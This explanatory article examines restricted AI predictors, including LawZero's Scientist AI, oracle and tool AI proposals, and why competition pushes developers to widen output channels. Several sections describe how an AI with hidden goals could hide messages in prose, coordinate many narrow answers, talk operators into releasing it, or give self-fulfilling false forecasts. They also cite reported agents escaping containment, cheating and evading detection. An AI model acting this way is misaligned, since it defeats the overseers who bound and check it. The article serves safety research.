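# Competitive pressure to widen the output channels of restricted AI predictors

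## What is a restricted AI predictor, and what may it output?

A restricted AI predictor is an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and may report its estimates only in a narrow form, such as a yes or no or a number between 0 and 1. Researchers have proposed such restrictions mainly for AI systems more capable than people. They reason that a system limited to short answers has fewer ways to do damage than one that writes freely or operates other software. An early version is the oracle AI, which the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* describes as an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions.

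The main current proposal for a restricted AI predictor is the Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is still building. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument that the Scientist AI would be safe.

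### Predictors and agents

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will work against a lung disease. A predictor uses the trial results, the compound's chemistry and the record of similar drugs to estimate the probability, and returns 0.64. What people will do after reading the number does not affect which number it returns.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and its reply is one of those actions. If training has given it the goal of pleasing whoever asks, and the person asking has invested in the drug, replying 0.90 serves that goal better than replying 0.64. If its goal is to get the drug to patients, it might reply 0.90 so that the next trial goes ahead, or arrange the trial itself. It might also reply 0.64 if the honest number happens to serve its goal, so a single reply cannot show which kind of system produced it.

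*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, breaks agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to learn and to reason from what one has learned. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible with few affordances and very little goal-directedness. Narrowing a system's outputs reduces its affordances but does not remove a goal that the network already has.

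### The range of outputs

An output channel is any route that carries what a system computes to people or other software. Engineers measure its width in bits. A reply chosen from N possible outputs carries at most log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them.

For text, we count tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The table applies this limit to the drug question, with illustrative lengths for each kind of text.

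| Output | Example | Arithmetic | Most bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" | log₂ 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | "Undetermined" | log₂ 3 | 1.6 |
| Probability to three decimal places | 0.640 | log₂ 1,001 | 10 |
| Choice from a list | One of 5,000 candidate compounds | log₂ 5,000 | 12 |
| Short answer | A dose and a schedule, in 10 tokens | 10 × 15.6 | 156 |
| Explanation | The reasons for the estimate, in 400 tokens | 400 × 15.6 | 6,200 |
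| Draft | A trial protocol, in 4,000 tokens | 4,000 × 15.6 | 62,000 |
| Command to other software | An order for a batch of the drug, in 20 tokens | 20 × 15.6 | 310 |

An answer-only design stops somewhere above the last row, since the system may reply to questions, usually briefly, but may not act. A probability-only design stops at the third row, and its reply is a number between 0 and 1 or a refusal to give one. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list of outputs judged safe. If the list is short enough, this oracle's output channel can be narrower than that of a system that returns probabilities.

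The figures for text are upper limits that real prose never approaches, since almost every possible string of 400 tokens is gibberish. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured how much information ordinary English carries. They ran a language model over 925 stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each token that came next. The less probable the token, the more information it carries. The average was 2.56 nats of information per token, or about 3.7 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which makes about 1,500 bits for a 400-token text. That agrees with the mathematician Claude Shannon's much older estimate of about one bit per character.

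Both numbers are approximate. One current tokenizer, used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), has 100,278 tokens. Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit per token, so with this tokenizer the ceiling for 400 tokens rises to about 6,600 bits. Scheibner and colleagues also found that in many kinds of text, characters keep getting easier to predict as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, so a long draft carries less information per page than a short one. Still, a page of plain English can carry about 150 times as much information as a three-decimal probability.

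The command comes last in the table, although it is short, because software executes it without waiting for a person to decide. A person reads an explanation or a draft before anything happens, and may decide to do nothing. For the same reason, even a single bit is a command if it is wired to a valve.

### What a limit in bits does and does not prevent

Counting bits is a good way to reason about hidden messages. A network might have a goal its developers know nothing about, and success might depend on getting instructions to an accomplice or to another copy of itself. Selecting one of 2ⁿ possible messages takes n bits. If the network can answer only yes, no or undetermined, it can choose among just three replies, all written by the designers. In a page of normal-looking prose, it can hide about 1,500 bits, or 185 bytes, through its choice of one natural phrasing over another, which is enough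 for a short set of instructions.

The limit applies only to each reply, though. About 150 probabilities together can carry as much information as the page of prose, if somebody collects them and the system can coordinate them. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues specify in the 2026 paper keeps no memory between queries, which makes such coordination harder.

A wrong answer can do harm even through a narrow output channel. When a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, a false "yes" takes up one bit and can kill the patient. The amount of harm depends on what people do with the answer and how much they rely on it. Narrowing the channel from a page to a bit does not protect the patient, and it may make things worse, because a page of reasons would give the doctor something to check. The safety argument for the Scientist AI does not cover this case, because it excludes harm from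 honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes deliberate misuse by people.

### How the Scientist AI produces an answer

The pipeline in the 2026 paper has three stages, and the drug question can run through all of them.

Before training, software rewrites every source to show what kind of evidence it is. It records direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that a named source made at a certain time and place. If a manufacturer announces that its drug halves mortality, the software records that the manufacturer announced this on that date. The system then has to estimate the probability that the drug does halve mortality. People write to persuade, sell and reassure, and LawZero worries that a model that learns to continue such text also acquires those purposes. Bengio and colleagues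 list requirements for this step but give no finished algorithm.

The trained predictor receives a query (x, y). The statement y might be that a drug will lower one-year mortality by a tenth, and the context x, which the predictor takes as given, might be the patient group and the dose. The predictor returns Q(y|x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability reached by starting from a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and updating it on every record in the dataset.

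The network can produce Q(y|x) in one pass. It can also use the Explainer, a component that proposes intermediate statements bearing on the query, for example that the compound reduces inflammation in lung tissue. The predictor, not the Explainer, judges whether each statement is true, and the system averages the predictor's estimate over several sampled sets of statements. If the query is about someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true, so that the predictor has to assess the claim itself as well as the person who made it. The operator can choose to release these statements with the estimate as an explanation trace.

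The scaffold is ordinary code around the model that controls what the model is asked and what reaches the user. It includes a guardrail, which queries the predictor again to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the chance of a harm that the designers have named. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the number. Otherwise the user gets a fraction between 0 and 1 written with B binary digits. There are 2ᴮ − 1 such fractions, and abstention makes 2ᴮ possible outputs, so one reply carries at most B bits. With ten digits there are 1,024 possible outputs, about as many as there are probabilities with three decimal places.

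Some predictions change the thing they predict, as when a published price forecast moves the market. For these the scaffold looks for a number q that remains the predictor's estimate once people have seen it:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y|x) = q))

Here Q̃ stands for the released prediction, and "do" marks its release as an intervention, separate from the evidence. Several values of q may satisfy the equation, or none. If forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would each be accurate once published, the paper has the scaffold choose between them under explicit rules that people can audit. So even a system that returns only numbers can have some influence over events.

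The same predictor can also supervise other AI. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assurance for whole AI systems, gives an example in which an agent's scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Scientist AI's predictor forecasts the consequences of such actions.

LawZero plans to use consequence-invariant training, which scores the predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. This training never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, after people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

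This rules out the usual recipe for chatbots, in which developers reward the replies that human raters prefer.

### Why restrict outputs

One reason to restrict a predictor's output to probabilities is to limit manipulation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes how training on user approval can lead to harmless-seeming flattery and then to deception. A system that writes prose can deceive through tone, emphasis, omission of facts, or guesses at what the reader hopes to hear. If it could return only a probability, it could mislead only by changing the number. An investor who acts on 0.90 when the honest estimate was 0.64 has still been misled, but others can at least compare the number later with what happened.

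The other reason is that the network may have goals nobody gave it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. Confining such a system to answers would give it fewer ways to pursue a hidden goal, but would not make it harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the first full account of the Scientist AI, acknowledges that answers still affect the world through the people who use them.

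If consequence-invariant training works, the Scientist AI should have no such goals. The 2026 paper tries to bound the chance that the training fails. By its theorem, the probability that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail is at most C × R. R is the largest share of these dangerous predictors, before training, among networks with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

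The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot could cause severe psychological harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 critical messages to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because a single flaw in what the network has learned about psychological harm could produce thousands of these errors together. Nobody can compute C or R directly for a real system. Narrow outputs provide a second safeguard in case the argument about training is wrong.

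### Outputs, training and competition

Restrictions on outputs and restrictions on training are easy to confuse because the Scientist AI has both. If a developer let an ordinary chatbot, trained on user approval, answer only yes or no, its outputs would be narrow but its goals would be as uncertain as before. A developer could also let a predictor with consequence-invariant training release pages of explanation, or connect it to an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that the overall system may then be agentic even though the predictor is not. Output restrictions can also be easier to loosen, since widening an output may only require changing the scaffold's code, while changing how a network learned requires a new training run.

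LawZero's plans create pressure for wider outputs. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named three uses for the Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and supporting research on safer and more capable AI. A guardrail that checks an agent's actions needs to output only a number, but a scientist who gets 0.64 for the drug will want to know why, then ask for a draft of the trial protocol, and before long want the system to book the trial. Other companies sell AI that does all of this. Buyers see a system's outputs but rarely how its developer trained it, so competition puts pressure on the outputs first. Can a developer keep the output channel narrow when its rivals do not, and if the channel widens, how much safety can the training alone provide?

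## What did the early oracle and tool AI proposals restrict, and what did they say about competition?

The argument about rivals goes back to some of the first detailed proposals for restricted AI, in 2011 and 2012. Those proposals differed in what they restricted. An oracle AI could only answer questions, and its designers were willing to limit its answers to a single word. A tool AI could produce long, detailed plans, but a person had to carry them out.

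### Oracles and one-word answers

In *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how people might get useful answers from a superintelligent oracle whose goals could be flawed. They analysed and criticised methods for controlling it, some of which limit what it may output.

One early oracle AI proposal would ban long undirected conversations with the oracle. Longer conversations, and ones where the operator has decided less in advance about what to ask, give a persuasive system more chances to learn what sways the operator and use it. A stricter version limits the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". For questions about a binary outcome, such as whether a treatment will work, the oracle could give a probability, with the warning that more significant figures mean more risk.

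Each extra decimal digit lets a forecast carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits of information. As forecasts, 0.64 and 0.6413907725 are nearly the same, and it would take an enormous number of similar cases to tell which was more accurate. But the last eight digits carry about 27 bits, enough to pick one of 100 million messages. Users lose almost nothing if those digits are rounded off. They lose far more from the ban on long conversations, because chat has become the ordinary way of using AI.

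The three researchers recognized that if being first brings a large advantage, competition rewards developers who cut corners, because precautions take time. But they left the design of institutions that might change those incentives outside the paper's scope. The paper explains how to restrict an oracle but gives a developer in a hurry little reason to do so. Even for a careful developer, they concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and would still be potentially dangerous.

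### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had come to the question a year earlier while evaluating the work of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. In May 2011 he telephoned one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records the call and the six weeks of emails that followed.

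Karnofsky's starting point was that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report the results instead of acting on them. Google Maps already worked this way. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and ask again. He sketched a general version in a few lines of code, which amount to this:

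best action = argmaxₐ U(f(a, D))

D is a fixed set of data, f predicts what would happen if someone took action a, and U scores that outcome by how well it matches the user's request. The program checks all possible actions and keeps the one with the highest score. Its last line calls a function named "report" to show the user that action and its predicted consequences. An agent could run the same calculation and then carry out the action itself.

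Tallinn doubted that the calculation would be harmless. He suggested that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. It might then be given a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). He asked what would stop it from doing damage while looking for the answer, if it wanted that answer badly enough and understood physics better than its makers. Karnofsky saw no reason for a prediction function to want anything.

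Tallinn and Karnofsky came closer to agreeing on how easily someone could turn the system into an agent. Tallinn described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the action that would best serve some goal, then takes that action. In his example, the program queries the oracle for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was probably easy, but he doubted that people would want to. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Companies have since built driverless taxis, which connect route planning to a car's controls.

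Tallinn then raised competition. If several groups ran such systems, he expected "enormous strategic pressure" to improve the predictions, to sabotage the other groups, and to cut the time a system spent waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but thought it hardly mattered. He expected the first reckless owner to use the system to develop superweapons and take control of the world, whether or not the system could modify itself. He thought even that owner would keep it as a tool, because letting it act on its own would endanger the owner too.

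That answer assumes one owner wins suddenly. Several companies have instead sold systems of similar ability for years, and none has ended the race by launching one. In this competition, delays matter a great deal, because a system that waits for approval before its next step gets less done for its customers than one that continues without waiting.

By late June Tallinn had summarized Karnofsky's position as a chain of claims: the first human-level AI would be a planner like Google Maps, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability that all of these were true below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing further evidence. Karnofsky replied that they disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a system.

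### The missing execution step

Karnofsky brought the idea to a wider audience in May 2012 with an essay called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In the relevant part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can program the summary and leave out the execution.

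He distinguished a tool from an oracle. In his reading, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an oracle was an agent trapped in a box. A tool in his sense has no motivations, so there is nothing to trap and no reason to expect deliberate trickery, although it may still misunderstand a question.

This makes tool AI much less restricted than the throttled oracle. A summary with alternatives and follow-up answers can run to thousands of bits. Karnofsky's tool can give users explanations and drafts as well as numbers, and is barred only from acting. He expected that restriction to loosen with experience too. Programmers could at first review a tool's proposals for collecting more data, then let it skip particular reviews once they had seen that the steps worked.

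Karnofsky's essay discusses what he called the race for power. Some people had told him that developers would choose agents to get ahead of other teams. He answered that a programmer who released an agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and would ignore the Singularity Institute's research too. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, but he did not describe the measures. His answer works better as a criticism of the Institute than as a defence of tools, because developers would still have a reason to race.

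Readers quickly pointed to less dramatic motives. One listed autopilots, trading algorithms and driverless cars as cases where people already let software act because of its speed and skill. A system administrator said that he writes a program to answer a question, and when it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He added that he learned to do this safely only after many errors. This is one person's account, but the mechanism requires neither greed nor a race, because each correct answer weakens the case for checking the next one. Another reader imagined a time when any student could afford the computing power for a dangerous agent, and asked whether people would be comfortable relying on "a mere gentleman's agreement" not to build one.

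### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that building a safe planner would take nearly the same people and mathematics as building a safe agent. He compared this to an expert who optimises orange sales and can also optimise banana sales. Both the planner and the agent need a predictive model of the world, and both have to locate the user within that model and work out what the user wants.

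He also questioned whether the steps in Karnofsky's program were as simple as they looked. Google Maps does not check every route, and no program could check every possible action in the world. A program must search selectively, and the result depends on how it searches. For difficult problems, the search itself may require invention. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of research and a cluster of computers to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, which route-finding does not require.

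Yudkowsky also worried about the "report" function. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check this even after hearing the reasons. Designers could require plans that users can understand, but the program would then have to choose its explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, and that choice can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the forecast comes true at no cost, even though the program has executed nothing. The Scientist AI's rules for choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts address a version of this problem, but they apply to a single number, and nobody has an equally compact rule for a page of explanation.

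Yudkowsky also denied that tool AI was such an obvious solution that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it. Prominent AI researchers had proposed many other solutions. He also rejected the claim that most software works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust the fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. He argued that people notice the small part of software that consults them, but that elsewhere human advice is usually too burdensome to obtain or adds too little.

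This is the part of the reply most relevant to competition. It isn't conclusive, because the examples are narrow systems that engineers can test thoroughly, and Karnofsky had said that people connect software to the world once they are confident it is safe. But it shows that human approval is a burden, which developers will try to remove wherever they think they don't need it.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued for full-time specialists. He wrote that whether to build a planner that cannot modify itself is a technical decision, and that whoever makes it should understand exactly what people gain by passing the plans through a human. He admitted that he had not got far in stating that gain precisely.

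### What Karnofsky conceded and what he kept

As the debate continued in the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent that weighs every computable explanation of its inputs. No computer could run AIXI, but the two men could argue about its equations. In his plan, a program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. They would repeat this until they trusted the results, "at which point more automation may be called for".

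Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, so its equations contain nothing that corresponds to a house or a person. Even a program with a better model would have to select which effects to report. He imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music. A program without information about how much people value music may omit this effect, and a list of every effect would be too long for anyone to finish. So a summary can mislead by omission even without any intent to deceive.

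Karnofsky conceded that these problems sounded very difficult and that he had done little to formalise the idea of a tool. He also found it plausible that human-level AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software. But he kept his main claim that software developers had repeatedly made complicated programs understandable through good interfaces, and that testing a system step by step was safer and faster than proving it safe in advance. Yudkowsky, commenting on the original essay, said he did not mean to deny completely that tools might be safer than agents.

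Several readers had objected that agents would outperform tools because no human slows them down. Karnofsky answered that the tool approach was probably the faster way to develop a capable AI. He may have been right, but the objection was about use, and tools could still lose customers to agents once a capable system existed. His own plan also ended in more automation. By this stage the two sides largely agreed that someone would add the execution step, and they differed mainly over how much testing could establish beforehand.

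### Bostrom's four types and Drexler's services

Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divided advanced AI into four types. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, and a tool is software that is not designed as an agent. Bostrom considered oracles that answer only with yes or no, or with probabilities, and noted that boxing methods, which physically confine a system or restrict its communication, apply fully to oracles. He also warned that an oracle could give its operator great power, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, and offers limited protection against foolish use. Building an oracle that can answer any question in ordinary language is about as hard as building general AI. Whoever managed it could probably also build a system that understands what people intend,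 so the operator of such an oracle would have to keep choosing not to build a genie.

The gap between the types can be very small. Bostrom's variants include a genie that shows a preview before it acts, which is close to Karnofsky's tool with an "execute" button added. But Bostrom did not share Karnofsky's confidence in tools. *Superintelligence 16*, from an online reading group on the book, summarizes his argument that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. On this view, a powerful tool may be dangerous in much the same way as an agent, and an openly agent-like design can even be more predictable. In July of the same year, Armstrong described the incentive problem in the title of a blog post, "Tools want to become agents", and the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued on economic grounds that agents would beat tools.

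Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from how developers produce AI and pictured general intelligence as a large collection of services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This puts no particular limit on the width of the output, so a translation service can return a whole book before it finishes. Drexler treated agents as one class of product among others and denied that progress in AI depends on them. If he is right, a developer can stay at the frontier of research without building an open-ended agent, but there will still be demand for one. A customer who only wants to make more money has an obvious use for a system that will accept that instruction and act on it.

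Neither side's predictions have fully matched what happened since. In 2023, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very unlike anything he had anticipated. The same year, a contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* said both sides of the 2012 dispute had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool side expected but remained extremely non-agentic. Companies have since released agents that write software and use other programs. The earlier lack of such agents was probably due more to the models' limited abilities than to anyone's restraint.

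### How LawZero's design differs from boxing

Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train the AI inside the box, which they call the Scientist AI, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. In this respect their predictor is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the Oxford oracle. But Karnofsky pictured code in which a programmer can see where calculation ends and execution begins. A trained neural network has no such visible boundary, so LawZero has to argue from the training process that no hidden goal has formed.

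LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also takes up Tallinn's worry about an oracle that wants its answers to be true. It gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. The player can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive.

Karnofsky most feared that a human owner would use the system to get whatever they wanted. LawZero's guardrail partly addresses this. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, which is far too high, so the system withholds the number. But an owner who controls the scaffold could remove the guardrail.

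Tallinn's master program would also go in the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues want any agency the system needs to sit there, where people can audit it. They leave the large question of whether agents built on top of the predictor are safe out of scope, as the Oxford researchers did with their institutions. That question became more pressing in 2026. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in his introduction to an interview with Bengio that year that the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had until recently been that the world wants agents and it isn't one. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

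## How much can be done with answers of a few bits?

The pressure to widen an output channel depends partly on how much useful work a narrow one can do, because a developer has little reason to offer more to customers who need only a yes or a no. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines two designs, a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits what the system may output, and a counterfactual oracle, which limits when it can earn a reward. The paper assumes a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape more than anything else, and has at least one possible output that would eventually get people to release it.

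### Picking from a list

Designers of a low-bandwidth oracle permit only answers that they are confident cannot lead to an escape. To allow a more general vocabulary, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit every shorter message. This extends the 2012 idea of allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but it depends on an accurate estimate of K, and nobody knows how to measure K for a system much cleverer than its users.

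The oracle also needs a reason to choose well. In the paper's example, L is a list of companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which stock will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait for the week to end. The oracle then receives the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the company it chose, |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is the chosen company's final rank. With five companies, picking the best stock earns (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1, picking the third best earns 0.5, and picking the worst earns 0. Random guessing averages 0.5. The answer carries only 2.3 bits, or about 10 bits if the list has 1,000 companies. An investor could make a lot of money from either answer.

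The reward has to be episodic, meaning the oracle optimizes only for its reward on the current question. An oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together get it released.

Even with an episodic reward, people see the oracle's answer before the outcome, so the answer can influence the outcome. If an oracle is asked which stock will perform best this week, and enough investors buy whatever it names, it can name almost any small company and turn out to be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, such as where the next earthquake will occur.

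### Answers that nobody reads

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what it expects. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o the forecast. If F has mean μ and variance σ², the expected score is −σ² − (μ − o)², which is highest when o = μ. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect μ or σ². *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines forecasts that do. The forecast with the highest expected score may then differ from the one the forecaster would believe after making it.

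*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a single number changes the outcome it predicts. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that probability correct. Announcing 0.8 does too, but that equilibrium is unstable. Announcing 0 would discourage everyone and, in Heitzig's equations, leave her with a 5% chance. If the oracle is scored by squared error, its expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 0.1 and 0.05 for announcing 0, so it scores better with the false answer than with the accurate one.

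The counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads. After it answers, a random device triggers an erasure event, E, with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, people never see the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known, scores the answer and pays the oracle. The reward is

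R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The oracle cannot change the probability, so it maximises the score. Since nobody reads o when E happens, o cannot influence F in those cases, and the ordinary argument for proper scoring rules works again. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. A message that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because they read it only after the oracle has shut down.

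Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stays hidden, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the forecast is published, investors and consumers react, and the profit becomes 70% of the hidden value plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits from the erased episodes alone. Its mean squared error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, if a company would make 6 with the forecast hidden, the oracle forecasts 6, and publication turns the profit into 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Even a perfectly trained oracle would make the same kind of error for every company with a nonzero profit. The real profits would be 30% higher than its published forecasts, giving a mean squared error of about 19.

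Whether 6 is a good answer depends on why someone asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. An emergency service, for example, needs a forecast of how many people a flood will kill if nobody hears the warning. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so users need not lose any real answers.

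The founder wants a different kind of answer because she is going to read it, and Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" for anyone who has read it. Bengio and colleagues took inspiration from an earlier counterfactual proposal, but their scaffold looks for a number that still holds after publication, which again leaves a choice between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a rule that leaves it no choice. Suppose the startup's chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and people never react to a range more extremely than to the single numbers inside it. The rule then gives the interval from 0.1, the value the founder would reach by asking repeatedly and taking each answer into account, to 0.4, the chance without an answer. A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling values alike gives 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder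 very little. At two decimal places, a range takes about 12 bits, compared with 7 for a single probability, so removing the oracle's discretion requires a somewhat wider channel.

### Questions that fit and questions that don't

A counterfactual oracle can release as much text as its owner likes and can answer several questions within one erasure event. It is limited by scoring, because an automatic system must be able to measure the true answer while the forecast is hidden. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

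Erasures also inconvenience users, who sometimes get no answer and must not put the same question to another oracle, because the original oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the other one's reply. When Armstrong announced the work in a forum post called *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested letting the oracle assume that all its later answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that it would then be describing a very improbable world, full of frustrated users who had asked repeatedly and got nothing. He preferred to make erasures rarer, but the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in 1,000 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about a million questions.

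The low-bandwidth oracle suits questions with a known list of answers and a result that people can judge before the episode ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate its range with the problem of choosing which research project to fund. People fund the oracle's choice and, for comparison, a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, because a sufficiently capable oracle can predict how they will judge. With a million projects on the list, the answer takes 20 bits. The comparison is expensive because half of the funded projects are random picks.

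Neither design allows the long discussions that people use to work out what they are really asking. Both are also poorly suited to questions whose answers can only be checked after decades, and to questions about outcomes that announcing the answer would determine.

### Splitting a question between oracles

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which gives the oracle 32 possible answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. The designers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but people would then read a 10-bit message, which nobody has shown to be safe. Each of the 32 answers may be harmless while some pairs of them are not. If neither oracle gets its reward until the whole answer is in, each can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to their release.

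Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first half of the answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before running the next. This works for finding a fault in a machine, where an engineer can confirm which half contains the fault before asking about a smaller part, but not for a password, because the first half can't be tested without the second.

Users can get around the limit too. Someone who wants a forbidden program can ask a yes-or-no oracle whether the program's first bit is 1, then ask about each later bit in turn. Each reply stays within the one-bit cap. A service that gives a million 5-bit answers a day releases 5 million bits, about the size of a novel in plain text. A cap on each answer therefore does little unless the developer also caps the number of questions and keeps people from joining the answers to related ones. Both measures are awkward for a business, because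 customers can open several accounts and a company that charges by the query earns more when they ask more.

### What people wanted to ask

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle, in a post titled *Contest* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. He set aside $350 for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. He announced the winners the following June in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*

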